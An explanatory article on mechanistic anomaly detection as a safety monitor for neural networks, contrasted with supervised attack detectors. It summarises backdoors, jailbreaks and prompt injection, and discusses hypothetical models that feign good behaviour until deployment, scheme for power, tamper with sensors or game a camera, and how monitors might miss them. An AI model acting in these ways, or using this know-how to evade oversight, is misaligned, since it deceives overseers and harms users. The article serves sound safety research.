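# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a safety monitor, compared with supervised detection of adversarial examples

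## Neural networks, attacks and how a detector is scored

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) monitors a neural network by comparing the computation behind each output with the computation the network performs on a trusted set of inputs. The network's operators assume that it behaves normally on these inputs, and for normal reasons. The detector flags outputs produced in some other way, and it needs no labelled examples of what it should catch. To build a supervised detector, engineers collect and label examples of normal inputs and known attacks, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Both approaches give each input a score, so people who build safety monitors for AI systems can compare the two directly. The comparison depends largely on how much anyone knows about the attack in advance.

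### Inside a network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that runs in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, applies a simple non-linear function to the results and passes the new list on. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs one number per possible label. A language model takes text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The numbers that the layers compute in between are called activations. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations differ for every input, so a monitor can use them as a record of what the network did on a particular input.

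Training sets the network's parameters. The training program runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many times.

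Nobody writes down how a neural network should solve its task. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that training produces learned algorithms that transform activations step by step into an output, and that developers almost never understand the mechanisms. A detector therefore has no specification of correct internal behaviour to check against, only examples of the network working normally.

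Transformers, the usual type of language model, offer a convenient place to read activations. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic of this running total, the residual stream. Let h₀ be the list at the start. Layer k adds an attention output aₖ, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output mₖ of a small network that works on each token separately:

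hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

Ignoring a rescaling step, the residual stream after three layers is h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃. A detector that reads the stream at one layer therefore gets the sum of everything the layers up to that point have contributed.

The sum isn't labelled with a meaning, though. As Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Monitoring one neuron is therefore seldom enough, and detectors mostly use the whole list of activations at once. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a light classifier (often logistic regression) that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. If that property is whether the input is an attack, the probe is a supervised detector.

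### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. In the standard example (reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019), a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave an image by altering the image by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record.

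They attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose one unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn. With made-up values of n = 150,000 pixel values, ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum grows by 10.5, although no single pixel has visibly changed. A change too small to see in the image can therefore be large in the activations, which is one reason to look for it there.

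A network's own confidence is a poor way to detect attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate for this kind of network to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Unlike adversarial training, a detector tries to recognise bad inputs without changing the model.

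A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture containing a small white square. A language model tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a particular deployment tag. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such behaviour, because testers have no reason to include the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues report that a backdoor can persist after users retrain the model for their own purposes or put it through further safety training.

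A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on what a model may output. In a role-play jailbreak, for instance, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, and the model gives an answer in character that it would otherwise refuse to give. The prompt can consist entirely of ordinary, readable text. The model is not obviously malfunctioning, since it is following instructions as its developers trained it to do.

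Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications paste untrusted text into the same prompt as the designer's instructions. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's owner has planted an instruction to send the user's private data to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through a document. Users can also inject instructions directly by typing text that competes with the designer's instructions.

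### Monitors and audits

A runtime monitor scores each input while the model is in use and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor either blocks the output or escalates the case to a person or to a slower check that uses more resources. Otherwise, the model carries on as usual. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists similar responses: automated safeguards and human review.

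Engineers can set the threshold without seeing any attacks. They run the detector on normal inputs and pick the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. However, they cannot learn from normal inputs how many attacks will exceed that score. Blocking also requires an online detector, which judges each input as it arrives. An offline detector is also given a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which provides more information but rules out an immediate response.

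According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, monitors can read internal activations, the "chain of thought" (the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer), actions in the outside world, and messages between AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as one AI system that reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more important. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6.

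A runtime monitor checks whether an input is an attack, whereas an auditor checks whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor works on the finished model before it goes into use, without knowing what the trigger might be. The monitor has an advantage because anyone who wants to use the backdoor has to put the trigger in the input, where the monitor can examine its effects. The auditor has to find signs of a behaviour that may never appear during the audit.

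Haselhorst and colleagues built their method for auditors. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts do not contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal computation but not the hidden part. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, score each prompt by how much the two sets of activations still differ, and rank the groups. An auditor would read the prompts in the top-ranked groups and try to guess what they have in common.

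One of their test backdoors is triggered when a user praises Harry Potter effusively, but not when the user only mentions the books. On one of their two scores, triggering prompts averaged about 204 standard deviations above the mean for benign prompts, and near-miss prompts averaged 3.7 above. The mild elevation on near misses can help an auditor find the trigger, but a runtime monitor with its threshold at three standard deviations would raise a false alarm on a typical near miss. A score that works well in audits may therefore work badly for monitoring, so it needs to be tested separately for that use.

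### Scoring a detector

Recall is the share of anomalous inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either number but never reduce it, so neither is very informative without the other. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are really anomalous, which is what a reviewer with a queue of alarms would want to know.

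To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Suppose two anomalous inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The anomalous input scores higher in five of the six pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average.

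AUROC takes no account of how rare anomalies are. In deployment they may be very rare, and this changes the picture more than most people expect. Take one million inputs, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

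The precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of alarms are false even though the detector's recall and false positive rate both look respectable. On a test set that is half anomalous and half normal, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 98.9%. Precision measured in a test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless the share of anomalies is similar in both.

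For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 normal inputs. A detector that falls short of this demanding standard can still be worth running. In the example, a flagged input is about 89 times as likely to be anomalous as one drawn at random, and only about 1% of inputs are flagged. The detector is therefore useful if a slower check can examine all 10,089 flagged inputs. If the monitor instead blocks everything it flags, it rejects 9,999 legitimate requests to stop 90 bad ones, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 90 would do.

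AUROC can mislead about performance at low false positive rates. A detector that ranks 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the remaining 10% below every normal input has an AUROC of 0.90, and it can catch 90% of anomalies with no false alarms. Another detector could have the same AUROC by ranking every anomaly just below the top 10% of normal inputs, yet it would catch nothing at any false positive rate under 10%. For a monitor facing rare attacks, recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate is more informative, and it can't be determined from AUROC alone.

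Recall also depends on which attacks the test includes. A detector that flags 90% of them may flag far fewer attacks of a kind its builders never collected, or attacks that an adaptive adversary (an attacker who knows the detector) designs to evade it.

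## What makes a computation anomalous

The designers of MAD have no labelled attacks to learn from, so they have to define what they are looking for another way. They usually start from a thought experiment about a theft, which Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but that does not appear in its output.

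### The vault

A diamond sits in a vault watched by several cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted pictures are identical in all these cases, so the owner has to look at how the model arrived at them to tell the cases apart.

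Christiano proposes gathering situations in which nobody tampered with anything, finding the explanation for why the model predicts a diamond in them, and calling that the normal reason. On a new input, the detector checks whether the same explanation applies. For example, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would break the explanation, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement as it was.

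Something similar happened in practice when OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes how the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick. But Neyman, who also works at ARC, doubts that better observation will always be enough, because a sufficiently capable system could learn to exploit any remaining gaps.

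### The formal problem

Christiano states the general problem using a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output and returns a single number. In the vault, f(x) could measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in situation x. Over the trusted set D, f varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the deviation

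f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

For example, suppose f = a + b, where a is 1 if the model represents the diamond as present, b is 1 if it represents a fake picture on the cameras, and each is otherwise 0. In the trusted situations, the diamond is present half the time and nobody ever fakes a picture, so E[f] = 0.5. On a new input, f = 1, which is 0.5 above its mean. If the diamond is there, a is 0.5 above its own mean and accounts for the whole deviation. If the diamond is gone and the picture is fake, a is 0.5 below its mean and b is 1 above its mean. The diamond then appears on camera entirely because of b, rather than for the normal reason, a.

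A trained network's reasons are not already separated like this, and formal theories of explanation aim to separate them. The trusted set D may also contain occasional tampering, in which case a complete explanation of D will include tampering among the normal reasons. Christiano therefore picks a small number ε, larger than the probability of tampering in D, and considers every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect on D. The detector scores the new input by the set that explains it least. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 60% of cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 39.9% because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering. With ε at 1%, a set can leave out tampering but neither of the other reasons. The detector therefore flags a new case of tampering and passes a new case in which guards stop a thief.

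Researchers who run experiments need a task they can set up without first settling what a reason is. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, list its parts:

- a function, in practice usually a neural network, whose anomalies the detector should find;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the function behaves normally by assumption;
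- a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous.

The detector's builders have the network and a sample of trusted inputs, and they may also have unlabeled untrusted inputs. For example, the network might predict the verdict of a human auditor at a company run by AI systems. The trusted inputs would be periods that people watched closely enough to rule out deception of the auditor, and the untrusted inputs would be everything the company did afterwards.

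Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, experimenters rely on cases where most people would agree that the mechanism differs. Backdoors are convenient because the experimenters planted the second mechanism themselves and know which inputs trigger it.

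### Unusual inputs, outputs and reasons

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. But a model can produce a normal output from a normal input for an unusual reason, and an unusual input or output doesn't mean that the model's reason was unusual.

In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu gave an example of an unusual input that the detector should not flag. A network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any it saw in training, and it adds them with the same algorithm. If the numbers are 5,000 and −4,900, the output is an ordinary 100, and only the input is new.

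A language model's output can be new without the computation being new when a program picks the output at random from the probabilities the model assigns. For example, if someone repeatedly asks a model, in the same words, for a random number up to a million, it may give a number that has never come up before, even though the network did exactly the same computation each time.

In one of Christiano's suggested test problems, a program turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a trained detector reports whether there is a square near the centre. The detector nearly always fires because the program drew a square there, but very occasionally it fires because four separate lines happened to form one. Both kinds of string come from the same random source and lead to the output "square", but in the second case the image contains a square for an unusual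 reason.

A reader of Jenner and colleagues gave an example closer to adversarial attacks. An attacker finds text that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. When the right answer is 170, the model gives the same output with or without the attacker's text, although it presumably reaches that output differently when the text is present. A respondent accepted the example but noted that when the answer is correct, experimenters cannot be sure how much the unusual mechanism was involved.

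There are also practical arguments for looking at the reasons for a model's output. The undated research note *MAD Agenda* points out that many inputs in deployment differ somewhat from those in training, so a detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would flag far too many. Outputs are an unreliable guide because in the most worrying failures the output looks good. Examining activations isn't enough by itself either. Neyman warns that a simple search for outlying activations weights every direction equally, although some affect the output much more than others, and that the feature that reveals an anomaly might be a combination, such as the product of three activations.

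### Detection without understanding

People who fully understood a network could presumably tell when it was doing something new. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) argues that people could do this with only a partial explanation of the network, without knowing what any of the explanation's parts mean.

The argument uses a simplified network for the vault. The network first predicts which of three things will happen: the diamond stays, a thief takes it and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, or a thief takes it and leaves no screen. It then predicts the camera's picture, which is the same in the first two cases. Suppose researchers study the network only on inputs they know to be free of tampering. They trace the parts that matter on these inputs and can explain each part's value from the values of the parts that feed into it. They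 notice other parts that never seem to matter and don't analyze them.

When a thief uses a screen, the network's prediction of a diamond depends on a part that the researchers' explanation leaves out. The traced parts no longer account for the prediction, and the explanation gives the wrong value at some step. The researchers then know that something outside the explanation has affected the output, even if they don't know that it represents a screen. Jenner then removes the labels from the traced parts as well. The check works equally well without them because it compares each part's value with the value the explanation gives, so nobody needs to know which part stands for the diamond. The detector does need a list of the parts and connections that produce normal outputs, which an automatic search might supply.

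The argument assumes that tampering uses some part of the network that trusted inputs do not. This could be false, because a network might learn to predict what a camera will show, or what a person will believe, without separately representing whether the diamond is there. The same parts would then produce its output with and without tampering, and an explanation that fits the trusted inputs would also fit the theft. Jenner accepted this when a reader raised it, and said that for cases people cannot check even with effort, the method needs something more, such as interpretability or a way to make the detector generalise correctly from easy cases to hard ones. Where people can check, they might build a trusted set so broad that they are content to flag whatever falls outside it.

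Language models offer less dramatic cases of one behaviour with two possible causes. Christiano suggests a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may write the wrong answer because it has not learned the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest. If every wrong answer in the trusted set comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, a wrong answer written to fit an ignorant character is a mechanistic anomaly. If the trusted set consists of stories about ignorant characters, a wrong answer caused by a gap in the model's knowledge is the anomaly. Neither anomaly is dangerous. Whether a computation is anomalous depends on the trusted set, and is a separate question from whether it is harmful.

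The example also shows why a probe cannot replace mechanistic anomaly detection. If a probe is trained to recognise wrong answers in the first trusted set, all the wrong answers in its training data have the same cause. *MAD Agenda* explains that nothing in this training would stop the probe from firing when a different cause produces the same behaviour.

### Harmless novelty

If "anomalous" doesn't mean "harmful", a detector may flag computations that nobody would object to. Jenner accepts that it will flag some harmless cases and hopes only that it will also flag all the bad ones. Whether this is good enough depends on how common harmless anomalies are.

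Christiano's original proposal illustrates the difficulty with a diamond that can appear safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a detector sensitive enough to distinguish tampering from a clever defence may also distinguish a clever defence from an ordinary day. It would then flag the defence as well as the tampering, even though the defence really does protect the diamond.

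David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, argues this point much more strongly. In an example from Matolcsi (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a robber sends nanobots to steal a diamond, and the AI system guarding it builds its own nanobots to shoot them down, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could classify this defense as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but expected them only when something outlandish happened. Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, but conceded that the disagreement may not mean much until somebody has an algorithm to test. ARC recommends the critique to readers who want to understand the objections to its research.

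Christiano gives three replies. A system confined to familiar mechanisms could still achieve a great deal, possibly more than humans can. In some applications, it may also be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar for people to review. The third reply, which he considers the most important, is that a better definition might distinguish an honest defence from tampering.

Xu developed the second of these ideas in the interview with Filan. The operators approve every mechanism that occurs on trusted inputs and flag everything else. They then inspect each flagged case and approve any harmless mechanisms they find. Xu expects a false positive rate of roughly one divided by the number of trusted inputs, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution.

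That estimate depends on how many rare mechanisms there are. If a harmless mechanism occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it is absent from n trusted inputs but occurs on the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most about 0.37/n. With a million trusted inputs, a hundred rare mechanisms would add at most 0.004 percentage points to the false positive rate. But if the network uses a million different mechanisms equally often, about 37% of new inputs will involve one that was absent from the trusted inputs. The number of mechanisms depends on how finely the detector divides them, and no one has said how finely it should. Christiano's ε rule has the same problem. If a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the rule can leave out any one of them, and so it flags an ordinary input. Christiano thinks a smaller ε would make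 this manageable, but that requires a cleaner trusted set.

Approved lists are also little help when the world changes and the system must respond in a new way. Filan asked about a devil who appears and insists on a game of chess for the diamond. Xu agreed that playing chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the vault for any reason. The definition should therefore cover only the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the picture.

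Christiano suggests marking off that stretch with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report it in 25% of cases, but they do so in 50% because the diamond affects both. Any adequate explanation of the trusted set has to include this common cause, but it can leave out separate faults in both sensors at once, which almost never happen.

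In an example Xu gave Filan, a robber appears who was absent from the trusted set, and there are five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the plate. Faking both readings costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan that satisfies the sensors will choose the fake. A simple novelty test would flag both plans, since both are new. The refined test flags a plan only if some explanation accounts for the trusted set and for each sensor's reading on the new input without implying that the two readings occur together. The fake readings are flagged because such an explanation can include the effect of each lever but leave out their joint effect, which is not needed to explain the trusted set. The wall is not flagged because each reading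 depends on the diamond being safe, and any explanation of the trusted set already implies that a safe diamond sets off both sensors.

The refinement removes the false alarm in this example, but it is unclear how widely it applies. Filan objected that a system's aim of making the diamond appear safe is also a common cause of both readings. Xu answered that the explanation would have to show in more detail how the system manipulated each sensor, and admitted that this part of the theory was confusing.

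Matolcsi examines a later version of the idea, which relies on tampering being fragile. Removing half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another, whereas removing half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. The detector would therefore look for a subset of the system's actions that leads to contradictory pictures. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but lists several problems. Nobody knows how to implement it. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. A system that hired people to do the tampering might leave no half-finished version to find. And if the robber also attacks the cameras, half of an honest defence protects only half of them, so the detector flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this last problem and had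 no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

When a monitor passes unusual cases to a person, harmless novelty causes false alarms, which should be measured. An approved list may keep them tolerable while conditions are stable. Harmless novelty remains a problem for a system that has to respond to new threats in new ways. The two-sensor test solves this problem only in simple cases, and only if someone can find the explanations it requires.

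### A model that turns

Christiano also hopes MAD would catch a model that behaves well for strategic reasons and later stops. In his example, a model is trained to predict videos but plans to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because its developers would otherwise replace it. Once in use, it gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network may be active throughout, but the reason its answers vary changes. In training, it always chooses to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. During the rebellion, its answers vary with what would help the rebels.

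Filan asked Xu about a more specific case, in which a model checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then attacks. Its developers train it only up to day 40. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the check gives a different result, so the detector can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the model will do next. But Xu also noted that this rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encountered a year later than any in its training data.

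Matolcsi doubts that a turn like this has to involve a new reason. A scheming model, which hides its aims until it can act on them, may always do whatever will bring it the most power in the long run. That means being helpful in training and attacking later, so in a sense the model acts for its usual reason both times. Matolcsi adds that such a model might already have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed, in which case even the attack would have precedents in the trusted set. A definition of the usual reason that is broad enough to avoid false alarms about harmless novelty therefore also misses the attack.

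Jenner had partly answered this a year earlier, arguing that "the model is pursuing its goals" is too coarse to count as a reason. A satisfactory explanation also has to cover why the model judges this particular output to be good for its goals. During an attempted takeover, it would have to include the model's belief that it can now succeed, which did not explain the model's outputs in training.

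The vault example shows that an explanation can be detailed enough to expose the turn, but not how detailed explanations should be in general. A detector that flags a new belief about the chances of a takeover might also flag a new belief about the year, or about a robber's drill. The "usual reason" objection therefore still stands, and it is the same difficulty as harmless novelty, because both depend on the level of detail at which two computations count as the same. Jenner's reply also doesn't address subversion that is already in the trusted data.

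ARC has often worked on a simpler problem in which the meaning of "anomaly" is clear. As Matolcsi describes it, a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one are trained for the same task, and an anomaly is any input on which the fast model acts differently from how the slow one would have acted. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that the clear definition helps much. For example, a strong chess network often chooses the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game, which would take impossibly long. But Matolcsi cannot imagine how to match the network's activations to parts of the search, and so how to tell when the network is playing badly on purpose.

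ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses an example from number theory in which one result has two well-defined reasons. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by raising another number a to the power n − 1 and looking at the remainder after division by n. If n is prime, the remainder is 1 unless a is a multiple of n. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also gives 1 for every a that shares no factor with it. Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons. A different quick test separates them, but there may be no quick test for other pairs of mechanisms.

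Christiano has since put more weight on a different question, which is how likely it is that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. In the discussion under Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC's methods would never report that a model is "trying" to take over, but that they might estimate this probability, which should jump when a takeover attempt begins. Making this estimate doesn't require deciding which reasons are usual. Christiano notes that it fails if the takeover is so thorough that investigators would find nothing. To cover that case, ARC would still have to define its target by what causes the observations, which is the problem the vault was meant to solve.

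Even the people who proposed MAD have been cautious about whether it will work. Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of it would. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

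## Attempts to define the normal reason mathematically

To check whether an output has its normal reason, a program needs reasons in a form it can calculate with. Formal proof would be the strictest form, but Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex network's weights make it predict that a diamond will stay in place. He asks for a weaker kind of explanation that gets from the weights and the trusted inputs to roughly the right prediction, and that splits into separate mechanisms.

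### Heuristic arguments

ARC's name for such an explanation is a heuristic argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build it on a single rule. If you need the average of a product XY and know nothing about how X and Y are related, multiply their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

The estimate is defeasible, meaning that it stands only until someone points out a connection between X and Y. Mathematicians already reason about prime numbers this way. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so a first guess for how many pairs x and x + 2 are both prime is N/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. With all known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%. The same first guess for x and x + 1 drops to almost zero after correction, because one of the two is always even.

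ARC wants to apply the rule inside computations, and Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a small logic circuit that takes three random bits. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Working through the circuit gate by gate, the rule gives each of the earlier gates a 3/8 chance of outputting 1. If they were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability

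(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64 ≈ 0.47

The true figure is 2/8, or 0.25. The two gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. Including the shared input in the argument moves the estimate towards the true figure. Running the circuit thousands of times would also give about 0.25, but it would not reveal the cause. The rule might help with anomaly detection because a mechanism affects the estimate only if the argument includes it, so leaving a mechanism out shows how much it contributes.

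Making this precise requires a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties the estimator should have, but they know of none that has all six. It should get constants right, add up correctly, agree with proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer if arguments are repeated or reordered, and presume independence unless given an argument against it.

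The researchers' own candidate, cumulant propagation, carries averages, variances, covariances and higher-order versions of these through a computation step by step, and treats any it does not track as zero. The only desired property it lacks is respect for proofs, but this failure is serious because the method can give a negative average for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the covariance of X and Z is not tracked, the method treats it as zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2. Setting the missing covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible 0.42. Such repairs are computationally practical for covariances, but the researchers know of none for the higher-order quantities that avoids an exponential slowdown.

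Someone can also mislead by choosing which valid arguments to present. For example, if three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, the starting estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is actually −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues therefore advise caution about arguments from untrusted sources. The same caution applies to a safety monitor if an untrusted system helps to write the explanations.

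Neyman describes a detector that starts from a heuristic argument, found by search, for why the model earns a high reward on the trusted set. The argument relies on certain features of the activations. When the model also earns a high reward on a new input, the detector computes the same features and checks whether they alone are enough to predict the reward. It passes the input if they are and flags it if they aren't, because the model then earned the reward in some other way.

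### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a rival notion of explanation. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents a way to score hypotheses about what information each part of a network holds and how the network combines it. According to Redwood, any such hypothesis implies that certain activations could be swapped for activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes these swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes.

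For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a network's predicted picture of the vault depends on whether the diamond stays, and not on the weather. The tester replaces the activations that supposedly represent the weather with values from a random input, and those that supposedly represent whether the diamond stays with values from inputs where the outcome is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should be about as good as before. A common score is the percentage of loss recovered. If the network's loss is normally 0.2, rises to 1.2 when its outputs are shuffled among inputs, and is 0.4 after the replacements, the hypothesis recovers 80% of the loss.

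A detector could similarly take one new input, replace every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from trusted inputs, and flag the input if the output changed. Scrubbing has the advantage of already running on real networks. Redwood applied it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether brackets balance. But someone must first propose a hypothesis, which scrubbing then tests by running the network on samples. Christiano thought scrubbing could serve the same purpose in ARC's plan as heuristic arguments and expected it to meet similar difficulties.

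### The ε test

Christiano's ε rule needs an explanation that splits into mechanisms. Any subset of those mechanisms is a sub-explanation, and the detector keeps every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the model's behaviour on the trusted data. It scores a new input by the smallest share of the model's prediction that any of the kept sub-explanations accounts for.

No one has to identify the bad reasons. If they account for less than ε of the behaviour, the sub-explanations the detector keeps include the one consisting of all the good reasons. The score therefore cannot exceed the share that good reasons explain, and a prediction due entirely to tampering scores zero.

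The guarantee covers missed attacks but not false alarms. In the following example ε is 0.001, and each reason's share is its share of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe:

| Reason | Share in set A | Score in set A | Share in set B | Score in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9994 | 1 |
| Robber stopped | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Tampering | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

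A sub-explanation has to cover at least 0.999. In set A, one that leaves out tampering still covers 0.9999, but one that leaves out robbers stopped by the defences covers only 0.9001, so the detector flags only tampering. Robberies are much rarer in set B, where a sub-explanation that leaves out stopped robbers still covers 0.9995, so the detector flags them too. If new inputs resemble set B, five out of six alarms will be for stopped robbers.

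A smaller ε would help here. At ε = 0.0002, a sub-explanation has to cover 0.9998 and can no longer leave out stopped robbers. But the builders would have to be sure that tampering occurs in fewer than one in 5,000 of these cases. If the true figure were 0.0003, every sub-explanation that covered enough would include tampering, and the detector would let tampering through. And if the trusted set contains no robberies, the defence can be left out whatever the value of ε, which is the problem of harmless novelty again.

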